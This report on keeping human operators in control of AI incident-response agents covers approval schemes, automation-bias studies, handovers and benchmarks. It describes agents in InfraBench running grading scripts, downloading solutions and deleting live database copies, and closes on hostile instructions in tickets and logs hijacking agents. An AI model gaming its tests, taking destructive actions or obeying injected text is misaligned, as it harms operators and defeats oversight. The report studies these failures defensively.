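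The operator also needs more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. If she only thinks that shifting 50% of the traffic is too much, the agent should propose a smaller share. If she suspects that the fault will move with the traffic, it should stop proposing shifts. With only a "deny" button, the agent may well propose 40% even when she objects to any shift.

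### Approving actions, plans or classes of action

So far the operator has been approving one action at a time. This gives her the most precise control, but it interrupts her most often, and she may approve several reasonable steps without noticing their combined effect.

She could approve a whole plan instead. For the checkout fault, the agent might propose moving half the traffic, rolling back East's release, checking East and then moving the traffic back. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a similar practice among 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Many drafted a plan with the agent before it started and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it while it worked. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable,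 and one of them usually had to stop it and start again. It makes sense for people who work this way to exercise their judgment on the plan, though the study relies on developers' own accounts and doesn't show whether their plans prevented mistakes.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents don't always do what they say they are doing, so approving a plan written in prose guarantees very little. The plan should be a list of typed actions, each with its own conditions, and the enforcement point should check every tool call against that list. During an incident, each step also depends on the result of the one before, so if West's failure rate rises after the first step, approval for the remaining steps should lapse.

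For changes to files, people can review the results instead of the commands. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem, YoloFS, holds back everything an agent changes until the user accepts or discards it. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user than the ordinary set-up and had the same success rate. An operator could review configuration files this way before they go live, but not a traffic shift, because customers feel its effects at once.

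A third possibility is to approve a bounded class of actions, as in ConLeash, a system built by Li and colleagues. When an agent requests to search a folder, for example, the user can permit all searches within that folder, and ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search elsewhere or delete something. The 16 study participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the same button gave unlimited use of the tool. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of tool calls, so ConLeash let them through without prompting the user again.

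Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions recorded by six developers. By their definition, the agents crossed a boundary 291 times, for instance by deleting a folder in a different project from the one the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these crossings. An ordinary "Always Allow" setting for a whole tool caught none, because it approves every later call to that tool. The comparison favours ConLeash because its designers built it to detect exactly these boundaries, and many of the crossings were probably harmless. ConLeash also uses a language model to interpret each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average.

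A broad approval also makes carelessness more harmful. ASU lets the approver tick "allow similar", which authorises later actions with the same recipient and most other details unchanged, within limits on the amount, the number of uses and the time. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this option cut the success rate of one attack from 20% to zero when the approver usually read the screen. When the approver approved 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also authorised later actions.

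For the checkout fault, the operator might let the agent move up to 10% of East's traffic at a time, at most three times in the next half hour, while West stays below 90% of capacity. ConLeash's rules can't yet include a time limit such as "allow for today", which a system for incident response would need. The permission should expire when the incident ends, even if the operator has granted it in every incident that month. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may simply have been tired of being asked. If the team wants the agent to keep the permission, an engineer can add it to the written policy, and colleagues will review the change during working hours.

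## Keeping operators in control during an incident

During an outage, an operator does more than approve or refuse an agent's actions. She is in control of the agent if she can understand the state of the service, direct the agent, stop it, and take over in time. She may have only some of these abilities. For example, she may be able to stop the agent without knowing what it has already changed, or understand the fault but lack the access to repair it. If a disk will be full in five minutes and she needs ten to work out what the agent has done to it, she can't take over in time.

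Google's repair agent, AI Operator, gives engineers several ways to stay in control. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a central screen displays the agent's reasoning, and the engineer on call can comment on each step or direct the agent to look elsewhere. The Red Button stops the agent. If the agent can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to the engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how quickly engineers understand an incident they receive this way, though research on older kinds of automation suggests that this is a weak point.

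### Situation awareness and automation bias

Situation awareness is noticing what is happening in a system and understanding what it means. An operator has it if she notices that one site has lost a fifth of its servers and realises that the site can no longer take all the traffic from another.

People who supervise automation often lose situation awareness and are then poorly prepared to take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they were receiving answers instead of working them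 out. How much control people kept over the task made a large difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore explores intermediate levels of automation, in which person and machine share a task.

Automation bias, the over-reliance mentioned in the AI Act, leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions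 for responding. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to alert them to six and gave wrong advice on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the six events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of six | 3.92 | no advice given |
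| Total score out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The gauges that contradicted the aid's wrong advice were on the same screen, yet nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed that advice all six times, and only one never did. The students did not trust the aid blindly, since on average they guessed that its advice was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

The aid still raised the total score, because ordinary events were much more common than its failures. Subtracting the ordinary events from the totals shows that students with the aid scored 5.6 on the twelve events where it failed, while students without it scored 11.8. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five. But this calculation counts every event equally, and some incidents do far more damage than others. An agent that saves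 ten minutes on each of fifty incidents does more harm than good if the operator then follows its advice to delete a live database.

Adding a second person may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. The participants were students in flight simulations, who knew their gauges far less well than an experienced engineer knows her service. Still, two engineers reading the same agent's summary may well miss the same thing, so one of them should watch the live graphs instead.

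### Duties of the commander, the operator and the agent

In a large incident, an incident commander usually coordinates the response while the operator works on the service. In a small one, the same person may do both. An agent that accepts instructions from anyone in the incident chat complicates this arrangement, because one engineer may tell it to move traffic away from a site while another tells it to move the traffic back.

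The commander should decide when the incident is over and which harm to accept, such as cutting off one customer to protect the others. The operator should choose the repair within those limits and be the only person who directs the agent. The agent collects evidence, proposes repairs and carries out those that the policy or the operator permits. Anyone responding to the incident should be able to stop the agent, because an unnecessary pause usually does less damage than a bad repair that nobody felt entitled to interrupt.

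The person approving a repair should also have no personal stake in the agent's diagnosis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends against giving oversight to anyone who benefits from the output being approved. An engineer who wrote the latest release, for example, may be too willing to accept an explanation that blames something else.

Everyone also needs to use the same words for the same orders. In Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria describes building a common list of mitigations for an agent. The list used "escalate" for passing a problem to another service's engineer, but some colleagues took it to mean raising the incident's severity, so the team changed the word to "delegate".

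### An outage from alert to handover

In the constructed example of the online shop, about 1,200 checkout requests a second begin to fail at the East site at 14:02. East received a new release at 13:51, while West still runs the old one and is healthy.

| Time | Agent | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04 | Receives the alert and starts reading logs, graphs and recent changes | Gets the same alert on her phone | |
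| 14:08 | Posts its evidence and what it has ruled out | Reaches her desk and reads the evidence | Joins and starts updating customers |
| 14:10 | Ranks three possible causes | Notes her own guess, then reads the ranking | |
| 14:12 | Proposes moving half of East's traffic to West | Checks West's live graph | |
| 14:13 | | Approves | |
| 14:14 | Moves the traffic | Watches both sites | |
| 14:17 | Reports that the traffic has moved but total failures haven't fallen | Has the traffic sent back and rules out further shifts | |
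| 14:20 | Traces the failures to malformed orders from one business partner | Proposes blocking the partner's orders | Agrees to cut the partner off |
| 14:21 | Blocks the orders at both sites | Watches both sites | Tells the partner |
| 14:26 | | Confirms that other customers can pay | Declares that the harm has stopped |
| 14:40 | Drafts the handover | Corrects it and hands over | Assigns the remaining work |

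The agent does its most useful work before the operator arrives. In the Google podcast, Haria estimates that an engineer typically needs three or four minutes to reach her desk. By then the agent has made the common checks, such as whether a new release is failing more often than the old one. If it hasn't found the cause, it can list what it has ruled out. His colleague Ramón Llamas estimates that this saves five or ten minutes at the start of an investigation. They also say that some of Google's tools gave times in different time zones, which engineers knew but the agent did not account for. A release that went out after a fault began could therefore appear to have caused it, so the team made every tool use the same time zone.

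At 14:10 the agent identifies three possible causes: East's new release, the payments database that both sites share, or something in the requests. The operator writes down her own guess before she reads the agent's ranking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest committing to an answer first in this way because people tend to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. Writing down the guess takes a few seconds, which is a short delay even during an outage.

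The agent should also give the evidence against each cause. West uses the same database and is healthy, which makes a database fault less likely. The release went out eleven minutes before the failures began, but that timing neither proves that it caused them nor rules it out. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a long-running study of analysts who used language models in a live security centre. The analysts mostly used the models to make sense of a situation and build context, and made the final judgment themselves. That study recommends presenting evidence instead of recommendations. During an outage, the operator needs a proposal as well, but the same screen should show her enough evidence to reach a different conclusion.

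She approves the traffic shift because it should halve the failures if the fault is in East's software. The traffic moves as planned, but about 600 requests a second now fail at each site. Because a command can work without fixing the problem, somebody has to check whether customers' requests are succeeding as well as read the agent's report.

The failed repair also helps narrow down the cause. West runs the old release, so the new release can't explain why the transferred orders fail there too. An operator who has followed the competing explanations can see this at once. If she had only clicked "approve", she might have accepted a rollback next, which would have taken 12 minutes while another 864,000 requests failed. An agent may reach the same conclusion, but the operator can check its reasoning only if she knows which explanations were still open.

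The last repair shows why the commander has a separate role. The partner's orders crash the programs that process them, which makes other customers' orders fail too. Blocking the partner is technically simple but may break a contract. The operator shouldn't have to weigh that risk while reading error logs, and the agent has no authority to decide whether to take it.

### Prior approval and veto periods

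In the example, the operator answers within a minute. At other times she may be asleep or on the phone to a supplier, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent should do if she doesn't answer.

With prior approval, the agent does nothing until someone agrees. With a veto period, it announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects. An operator who misses an approval request prolongs the outage, but if she misses an announcement, a bad action may go ahead. Skitka's students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, so a company shouldn't count on someone noticing an error that the announcement doesn't mention.

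A veto period can still be a better choice than prior approval. Suppose the operator will take ten minutes to answer. With a two-minute veto period, a good traffic shift starts eight minutes sooner. If it prevents 600 failed requests a second, the earlier start prevents 288,000 failures. A bad shift that makes West fail 2,400 requests a second causes the same number of failures if software reverses it after two minutes. On average, the veto period then prevents more failures than it causes as long as more than half of the proposed shifts are good. Without automatic reversal, the bad shift continues for eight minutes until the operator answers, and about 1.15 million requests fail. At least four in five shifts would then have to be good for the veto period to prevent as many failures as it causes.

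The harm from a permanent deletion has no such end point. An action that nobody can undo should never run because nobody objected. Even for reversible actions, silence is poor evidence of consent, since the agent can't distinguish an operator who has read the proposal and agrees from one whose phone has no signal. The company should use a veto period only for actions it would be willing to let the agent take with nobody watching. The wait then gives an attentive operator a chance to object based on what she knows, but the action's safety doesn't depend on her being there.

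| Action | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Software can undo it within minutes, and the policy would let the agent act alone | The action runs when the veto period ends. Software reverses it if failures rise. |
| Someone can undo it, but slowly or only in part | Nothing runs. The request goes to a second engineer and then to the commander. |
| Nobody can undo it, or nobody knows whether they can | Nothing runs, however long the silence lasts. The agent keeps investigating and looks for a reversible repair. |

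Moving the checkout traffic is hard to place in these rows because it can be reversed quickly, except for the lost baskets. A shop would probably accept that loss to end an outage. Somebody should decide this when writing the policy, because the classification determines whether the agent can move the traffic while everyone is asleep.

The operator also needs a "hold" button that pauses the countdown without rejecting the action, so that she can finish reading. Only one veto period should run at a time for each service. Otherwise a large outage could start ten countdowns at once, and actions would go ahead because nobody could read fast enough to veto them. As with any approval, the enforcement point should recheck the action's conditions just before it runs.

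### A usable handover

A handover takes place whenever responsibility moves, such as when an agent gets stuck or an engineer's shift ends. The person taking over needs to know what has happened, what is true now and what remains to be done. At 14:40, the handover for the checkout outage might contain the following:

- **Actions taken.** 14:14: half of East's traffic moved to West. 14:18: traffic returned to East. 14:21: the partner's orders blocked at both sites.
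- **Current state.** Fewer than 0.1% of other customers' requests are failing at either site. The partner cannot place orders.
- **Evidence.** Failures followed the partner's orders from East to West and stopped when the block began. (Links to the graphs and to one malformed order.)
- **Rejected hypotheses.** East's new release, because the same orders failed on West's old one. An overloaded payments database, because West used it without trouble before the shift.
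- **Unfinished work.** Make checkout reject malformed orders without crashing (checkout developers). Find out why the payments database stopped reporting at 14:06 (database team). Lift the block once the fix is live (next operator).

Listing the rejected hypotheses saves the next engineer from repeating the same checks. It also lets her reopen a question if the evidence turns out to be wrong, for instance if West had received the new release after all. Listing the unfinished work matters most when a measure is temporary. The block has ended the outage for everyone else, so no alarm will go off to alert anyone that the partner still can't trade.

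When AI Operator can't solve an incident, it posts its whole investigation history to Google's incident screen so that the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report whether engineers find this history easy to use. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval requests, people decided faster when facts were organised by consequence than when the same facts were presented as a full log. A handover should probably likewise begin with a short account of the current state, followed by the history.

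The agent's reasoning also needs to stay separate from the record of its actions. Conklin and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match the computation that produced its answer. The list of actions should therefore come from the enforcement point's log, and the agent's explanation of the cause can be included as a theory.

The log may still leave out what people did. Google found that records of engineers' actions during an incident are usually scattered across chat messages, notes and typed commands, and built a system that assembles them into one timeline. Google built it for later analysis and for training agents, but the timeline would also be useful during an incident. Without it, an agent that resumes an investigation may mistake an operator's manual restart of a server for a symptom.

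Finally, the person taking over should say back the current state and what she will do next. If she can't do that without opening the history, the previous operator should stay a little longer. The agent's locks and any temporary permissions have to pass to her at the same time.

### Google's results for assisted engineers

Google has published figures for how much two of its tools speed up incident response, and both tools assist human responders. Its Incident Hypothesis tool, which suggests a probable cause, produced the 10% cut in mean time to mitigate mentioned earlier. Investigation Dashboards collect the relevant evidence for an incident on one screen, using over a hundred automated checks that product teams wrote. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut mean time to mitigate by roughly 44% for supported incidents.

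Google measured both figures itself. The 10% figure is better evidence because it comes from a controlled comparison. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain what they compared to get the 44% figure, and the supported incidents may be the ones whose causes are easiest to find. The dashboards also increased the number of findings by 195%, but the extra findings only help if they are relevant.

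The two figures suggest that a company can get a substantial part of the benefit while engineers still choose the repair. Neither figure measures autonomous repair, and Google has not published a time saving for AI Operator. The two percentages should not be added together because the same incident may benefit from both tools.

### Attention during a busy incident

An agent that provides evidence quickly can also overload operators with it. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. Analysts sensibly ignore the types of alert that are usually harmless, but then they miss the rare real one. Severe stress also narrows attention, so an operator concentrating on East's graph may not see a warning about West at the edge of her screen.

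One paper proposes a system for submarine crews, who have to watch for cyberattacks while steering and tracking other vessels. The system estimates the crew's workload from data the boat already collects, such as its depth, the number of vessels nearby and its recent manoeuvres, so nobody has to wear a sensor. It separately estimates the boat's exposure to attack. It hides low-value alerts when the workload is high, but lowers the threshold for showing an alert when exposure is high, even if the crew is busy.

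This separation would improve on the rule in Dai and colleagues' repair system, which lets an agent act alone more often when engineers are busy. A company could estimate workload from the number of open incidents and recent pages, and use the estimate to decide when to postpone routine messages. A deployment in progress is reasonably comparable to the submarine's exposure, because it makes a mistaken repair more dangerous however busy the operator is.

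Under Conklin and colleagues' design, as under Dai and colleagues' rule, the machine handles more alerts by itself at busy times, and people may get used to leaving everything to it. Conklin and colleagues therefore require the system to keep every alert it handled alone for later audit, and to send people a regular sample to review. They have not tested the system, and they call its central assumption, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis.

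### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

Operators' skills can decline over years, and Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation may make this worse in an influential paper about industrial process control. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process and unusual actions are necessary, so Bainbridge argued that they should then be more skilled and less busy than average. But someone who has only been monitoring a machine has had little practice and may not know the process well enough to invent a new strategy. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes a related passage, in which Bainbridge points out that designers leave people the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate, so the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of hard cases and little support.

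Google's plans fit this description closely. It wants agents to handle routine, predictable incidents so engineers can concentrate on novel and complex ones. Yet Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when those skills don't scale. They expect engineers to become architects who set limits for the agents, choose their test cases and supervise their behaviour.

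Engineers still need to recognise a wrong diagnosis, understand how services depend on one another and restore a service when the agent or its tools are down. Google's design relies on these skills because AI Operator hands engineers the incidents it can't solve. Some manual skills matter less. An engineer who moves traffic between sites by typing twenty commands from memory is slower than one who uses a well-tested tool, and no safer. At Google's size, people can't make every repair by hand anyway.

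Haria, also at Google, said in the podcast that he would not want language models to shield engineers from outages. He argued that engineers improve their designs because they have lived through failures, and that if an agent quietly deals with everything, "we'll never learn". This is also a problem for Google's plan, because the architects who write the agents' limits need to know how systems fail. Llamas said that all the agents he had seen still needed a person's approval before some actions, so the risk was mostly in the future at the time of the podcast.

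Little direct evidence exists about skill loss among engineers who work with repair agents. Budichenko's slides for a 2026 conference, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, claim that senior engineers' skills have declined and that junior engineers never learned to work manually, but give no source. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research from other settings, including studies of writing and programming. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. That difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show how much skill engineers will lose.

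### Drills and work without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. They argue for these measures but do not test them, so a company has to judge the measures mostly by their cost and the skills they exercise.

A drill recreates an incident on a test system, so the organisers can make the agent fail on purpose without putting users at risk. They should include faults that the agent never mentions as well as confident wrong diagnoses, because the training in Skitka and colleagues' study didn't reduce omission errors. Good drills need realistic data. Dashboard data might last 20 or 30 days, in Haria's example, so engineers have to save the logs and graphs from a useful incident soon after it ends. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether people notice. In incident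 response, this should be done only in drills, because someone might approve the planted error on a live system.

Manual rotation gives more realistic practice because the incidents are real, but users wait longer for a fix. If Google's 10% saving applied, an incident that takes 54 minutes with help would take an hour without it. A company can reduce this delay by limiting manual work to minor incidents and letting the agent investigate in the background. The engineer works alone for the first ten minutes, then opens the agent's findings and compares them with her own. If the incident gets worse, she opens them immediately.

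In an agent-free exercise, the whole team switches the agent off for an hour or two on a quiet day and does routine work by hand, such as rolling back a release. This tests access as well as skill. Engineers may discover that an emergency credential has expired or that only the agent still has permission to use a tool. The slow restarts in the S3 outage were a surprise of this kind, and such surprises do much less harm when they happen on a quiet day.

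Frequent drills and occasional exercises without the agent seem worthwhile for any team that may have to take over from one. Manual rotation is harder to justify where outages are expensive or engineers still handle plenty of incidents themselves.

### The runbook study

Teams can also preserve knowledge in runbooks, the written steps for handling known types of incident. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested whether an agent could help. Eight engineers who shared on-call duty for a data-reporting service used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7. When a ticket arrived, the agent consulted the runbook, examined logs and posted its findings, usually within 36 seconds. The engineers then resolved the ticket themselves. In a second phase, another agent compared the first agent's advice with what the engineer had done and suggested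 changes to the runbook.

D'Antonio and Xie planned two eight-week phases, though their figures for the second cover nine weeks. Adding up their weekly figures gives these results:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2, with suggested runbook changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Mean time to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Mean time to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
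| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in resolution time. The average for phase 1 alarms fell from 12.9 days in week 3 to less than a day in week 8, but in phase 2 it varied between about one and nearly nine days, with no clear trend. They had no control group and report no figures from before the agent was introduced, so the study can't show that the agent made anyone faster. Resolution times measured in days are also weak evidence about outages that engineers have to end within minutes.

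The rate of runbook changes fell by more than half after the agent began suggesting them. The second phase had twice as many tickets, and D'Antonio and Xie observed that engineers tended to make fewer changes in their busiest weeks. They conclude that suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. The runbooks grew from about 61,000 to 82,000 words over the study, but their specificity score fell slightly. The researchers doubt that this score measures vagueness well.

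The engineers praised the system. D'Antonio and Xie write, without having measured it, that new team members learned procedures faster by watching its suggestions. Those suggestions still needed review, such as when the agent recommended checking a log file that didn't exist and an engineer removed the suggestion before it reached the runbook. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because it may treat its mistakes as evidence.

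In one incident, a faulty internal library caused a failure that no runbook covered. The agent found only a loosely related page that didn't help, so the on-call engineer solved the problem using intuition built through practice, then wrote a new runbook. Over the 17 weeks, the team handled 232 tickets, an average of 29 per engineer. If an agent had resolved nine in ten alone, each engineer would have handled about three, probably the hardest ones.

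## Testing the guardrails and judging deployment reports

Counting how often a repair agent fixes a deliberately broken service misses much of what matters on a live system. If the disk under an orders database is full, an agent that deletes old log files and an agent that deletes the backups can both restore the service, and both count as successes. So does an agent that restarts six healthy services before it reaches the faulty one. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, similarly criticises benchmarks for security incidents because they confuse taking an action with taking the right one.

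A success rate is also a poor measure of a guardrail. One that refuses every request never lets a harmful action through, but the outage continues. A useful test therefore reports several measures together:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Executed actions that lose data, degrade a healthy service or break a policy, as a share of all executed actions | A low rate may still include a deleted database |
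| Blocked safe actions | Safe requests that a guardrail refuses, as a share of all safe requests | Somebody has to decide which requests were safe |
| False remediation | Executed repairs that fail or make the incident worse, as a share of all decisions | It falls whenever the agent escalates more |
| Time to mitigate | Time from the start or detection of the fault until the harm stops | It improves if testers leave out failed runs |
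| Escalations | Incidents that the agent passes to a person, as a share of all incidents | A low share may mean that the agent doesn't recognise its limits |
| Successful rollbacks | Rollbacks that restore the earlier state, as a share of all attempted rollbacks | It ignores damage that nobody tried to undo |

Testers should define harm before the test starts. They also need to monitor healthy services and stored data throughout, because checking only the repaired service would miss deleted backups.

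### SREGym

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes clusters. The clusters run research applications, such as a social network and a hotel booking site, with simulated users. The agent can read metrics and logs and run any `kubectl` command. It first submits a diagnosis, then attempts a repair and reports when it has finished.

For each problem, SREGym creates a real defect. It might put a wrong port number in a configuration file, deploy buggy code or make the operating system return errors when a program reads from disk. Some older benchmarks only produce symptoms, for example by repeatedly killing pods, and the only fix is to stop the tool that kills them. In two of those benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could find the fault-injecting program and switch it off, but SREGym hides its own. SREGym can also add noise, in the form of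 brief disturbances that clear up by themselves. In the noisy runs, two of these began every five minutes and lasted two minutes.

A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Each agent attempted every problem three times. In each table cell, the first figure is the result without noise and the second is the result with noise.

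| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

The difference between the last two columns shows how many repairs worked even though the submitted diagnosis was wrong. These were 16% to 36% of the successful repairs. Some of these agents corrected themselves after seeing that the fault persisted. Others matched a symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause, and that remedy may not work on the next incident with the same symptom.

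The agents did much worse on 13 problems involving kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. Without noise, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28.2% of runs on these problems. In one problem, a failing disk returned intermittent read errors. Every agent blamed the application, and none proposed checking the disk.

SREGym doesn't count damage by the agent separately. Lasting damage to the application should fail the final health check, but a brief outage during the repair doesn't lower any score, and neither does an unnecessary change that leaves the system healthy. The agents do make such changes. Clark and colleagues found that they tend to treat the first oddity they notice as the fault. In one problem, the front end of an online shop had lost a setting, but Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit. Raising that limit would change a service unrelated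 to the outage. The most common change Claude Code and Codex made was restarting services, and on a live system each restart could interrupt customers.

The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. Clark and colleagues write that two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, used SREGym in their releases. A company comparing such scores should check whether the runs included noise, because noise cut Stratus's repair rate with Sonnet 4.6 by 17 points.

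### InfraBench

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has only 12 tasks but checks the results more thoroughly. The tasks run in containers, on virtual machines or on physical servers, and include restoring power to a server, recovering a damaged database and repairing degraded storage. Software rebuilds the environment, with its fault, before each attempt. The agent then has full administrator rights, usually for 30 minutes.

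Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a coding tool, giving each one three attempts per task. They did not test OpenAI's models. The score is the weighted share of checks that an attempt passes, with more weight on checks that most agents fail. The table shows the highest-scoring model from each of the nine vendors.

| Model | Mean score | Attempts that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
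| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 77.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 72.6% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.6% | 47.2% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 53.0% | 38.9% |

Newer models did better with the same tool. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.6%, Sonnet 5 77.2% and Opus 5 83.1%. But even Fable 5 left something wrong in more than a fifth of its attempts.

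The agents were best at getting a service running again. Across all combinations, they passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair survived a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not apply more widely. One of these tasks recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity. Agents often restored the service but left the incident marked as open, which could mislead the next engineer.

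InfraBench counts damage that the agent causes. Some checks fail if the agent damages the original data or makes other servers unreachable, and the attempt scores zero if the damage prevents the checks from running. In the university task, some agents corrected the identity but cut off another server, so they received credit for the repair but lost credit for cutting off the server.

Even inspecting a system can do harm. In one task, the data needed for recovery was in a database's write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database. Opening the database before copying that file could trigger an automatic cleanup that discarded the data. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. Read-only permission would have prevented the data loss only if it also stopped the database program from writing.

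A language model also reviewed 16,511 recorded commands for dangerous behaviour and flagged 27, including commands that deleted live database copies and two that switched off a security feature on an entire group of servers. Twenty-two of the 27 were attempts to inspect the test itself; for example, one agent ran the grading script and another downloaded a published solution. Gao and colleagues kept these runs in the scores and disclosed them. Many logs were missing and the review may have been incomplete, so 27 is a minimum.

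SREGym and InfraBench both test agents with very broad powers, so neither shows how well a guardrail works. A company could find out by putting its own enforcement point between the agent and the test system, then running every problem with and without it. The comparison would show how much harm the guardrail prevents and how many good repairs it blocks.

### Google's nightly evaluations

Public benchmarks use other people's systems, while Google tests its agents every night on a rolling set of its own recent incidents. The evaluation also decides whether a new release of an agent can go out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of data, based on how reliable the "correct" answer is:

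- **Bronze:** simple automatic rules assign the answer.
- **Silver:** a program assigns the answer, and Google calibrates its confidence against gold data.
- **Gold:** human experts have verified the answer.

Experts can't check every incident, so Google regularly picks a varied sample for them. Their labels show how far to trust the automatic ones. Suppose an automatic system labels 90 of 100 repairs as correct. Experts find that a tenth of the repairs labelled correct were wrong, and a fifth of those labelled wrong were correct. The true number of correct repairs is about 81 + 2 = 83, so a company that trusted the automatic labels would count 10 errors per hundred repairs instead of about 17.

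A language model grades the agent's investigation, and a stricter program compares the final repair with the gold answer. When the agent fails, the language model can also write a critique and file a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

Checking whether an agent's proposal exactly matches the engineer's fix is a good way to catch vague advice, but it can't measure harm. If the engineer ended an incident by rolling back a release, an agent that proposed switching off the faulty feature would be marked wrong, even though its proposal might have been safer. An agent that proposed deleting the database would get the same mark. A company using this method should also have experts grade how much damage each proposal marked wrong would have done.

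The gold data also has a weakness. When an engineer declares an incident over, software suggests which actions ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible mistake, which then becomes a gold answer. A second expert could check some of the accepted suggestions to estimate how often this happens. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the agent's success or harm rates from these evaluations.

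### Hostile instructions in logs and tickets

Past incidents rarely include an attacker trying to control the agent, but the agent reads text that outsiders can influence, such as customers' support tickets, logged visitor input, and web pages returned by a tool. If this text contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from the operator.

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* presents a design called GIRA that separates proposing an action from authorising it. Its multi-layered safety gate can block a proposed tool call, rewrite it (for example, as a dry run) or pass it to a person. Even if hostile text manipulates the model into proposing a tool call, that call must still pass the gate.

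The same paper proposes a protocol for testing such designs. Simulated incidents include hostile instructions in tickets, logs or tool results. The testers measure how often those instructions succeed and how often the agent takes any unauthorised action. They also measure blast radius and the time to detect and mitigate each incident, so a gate can't score well just by blocking every action.

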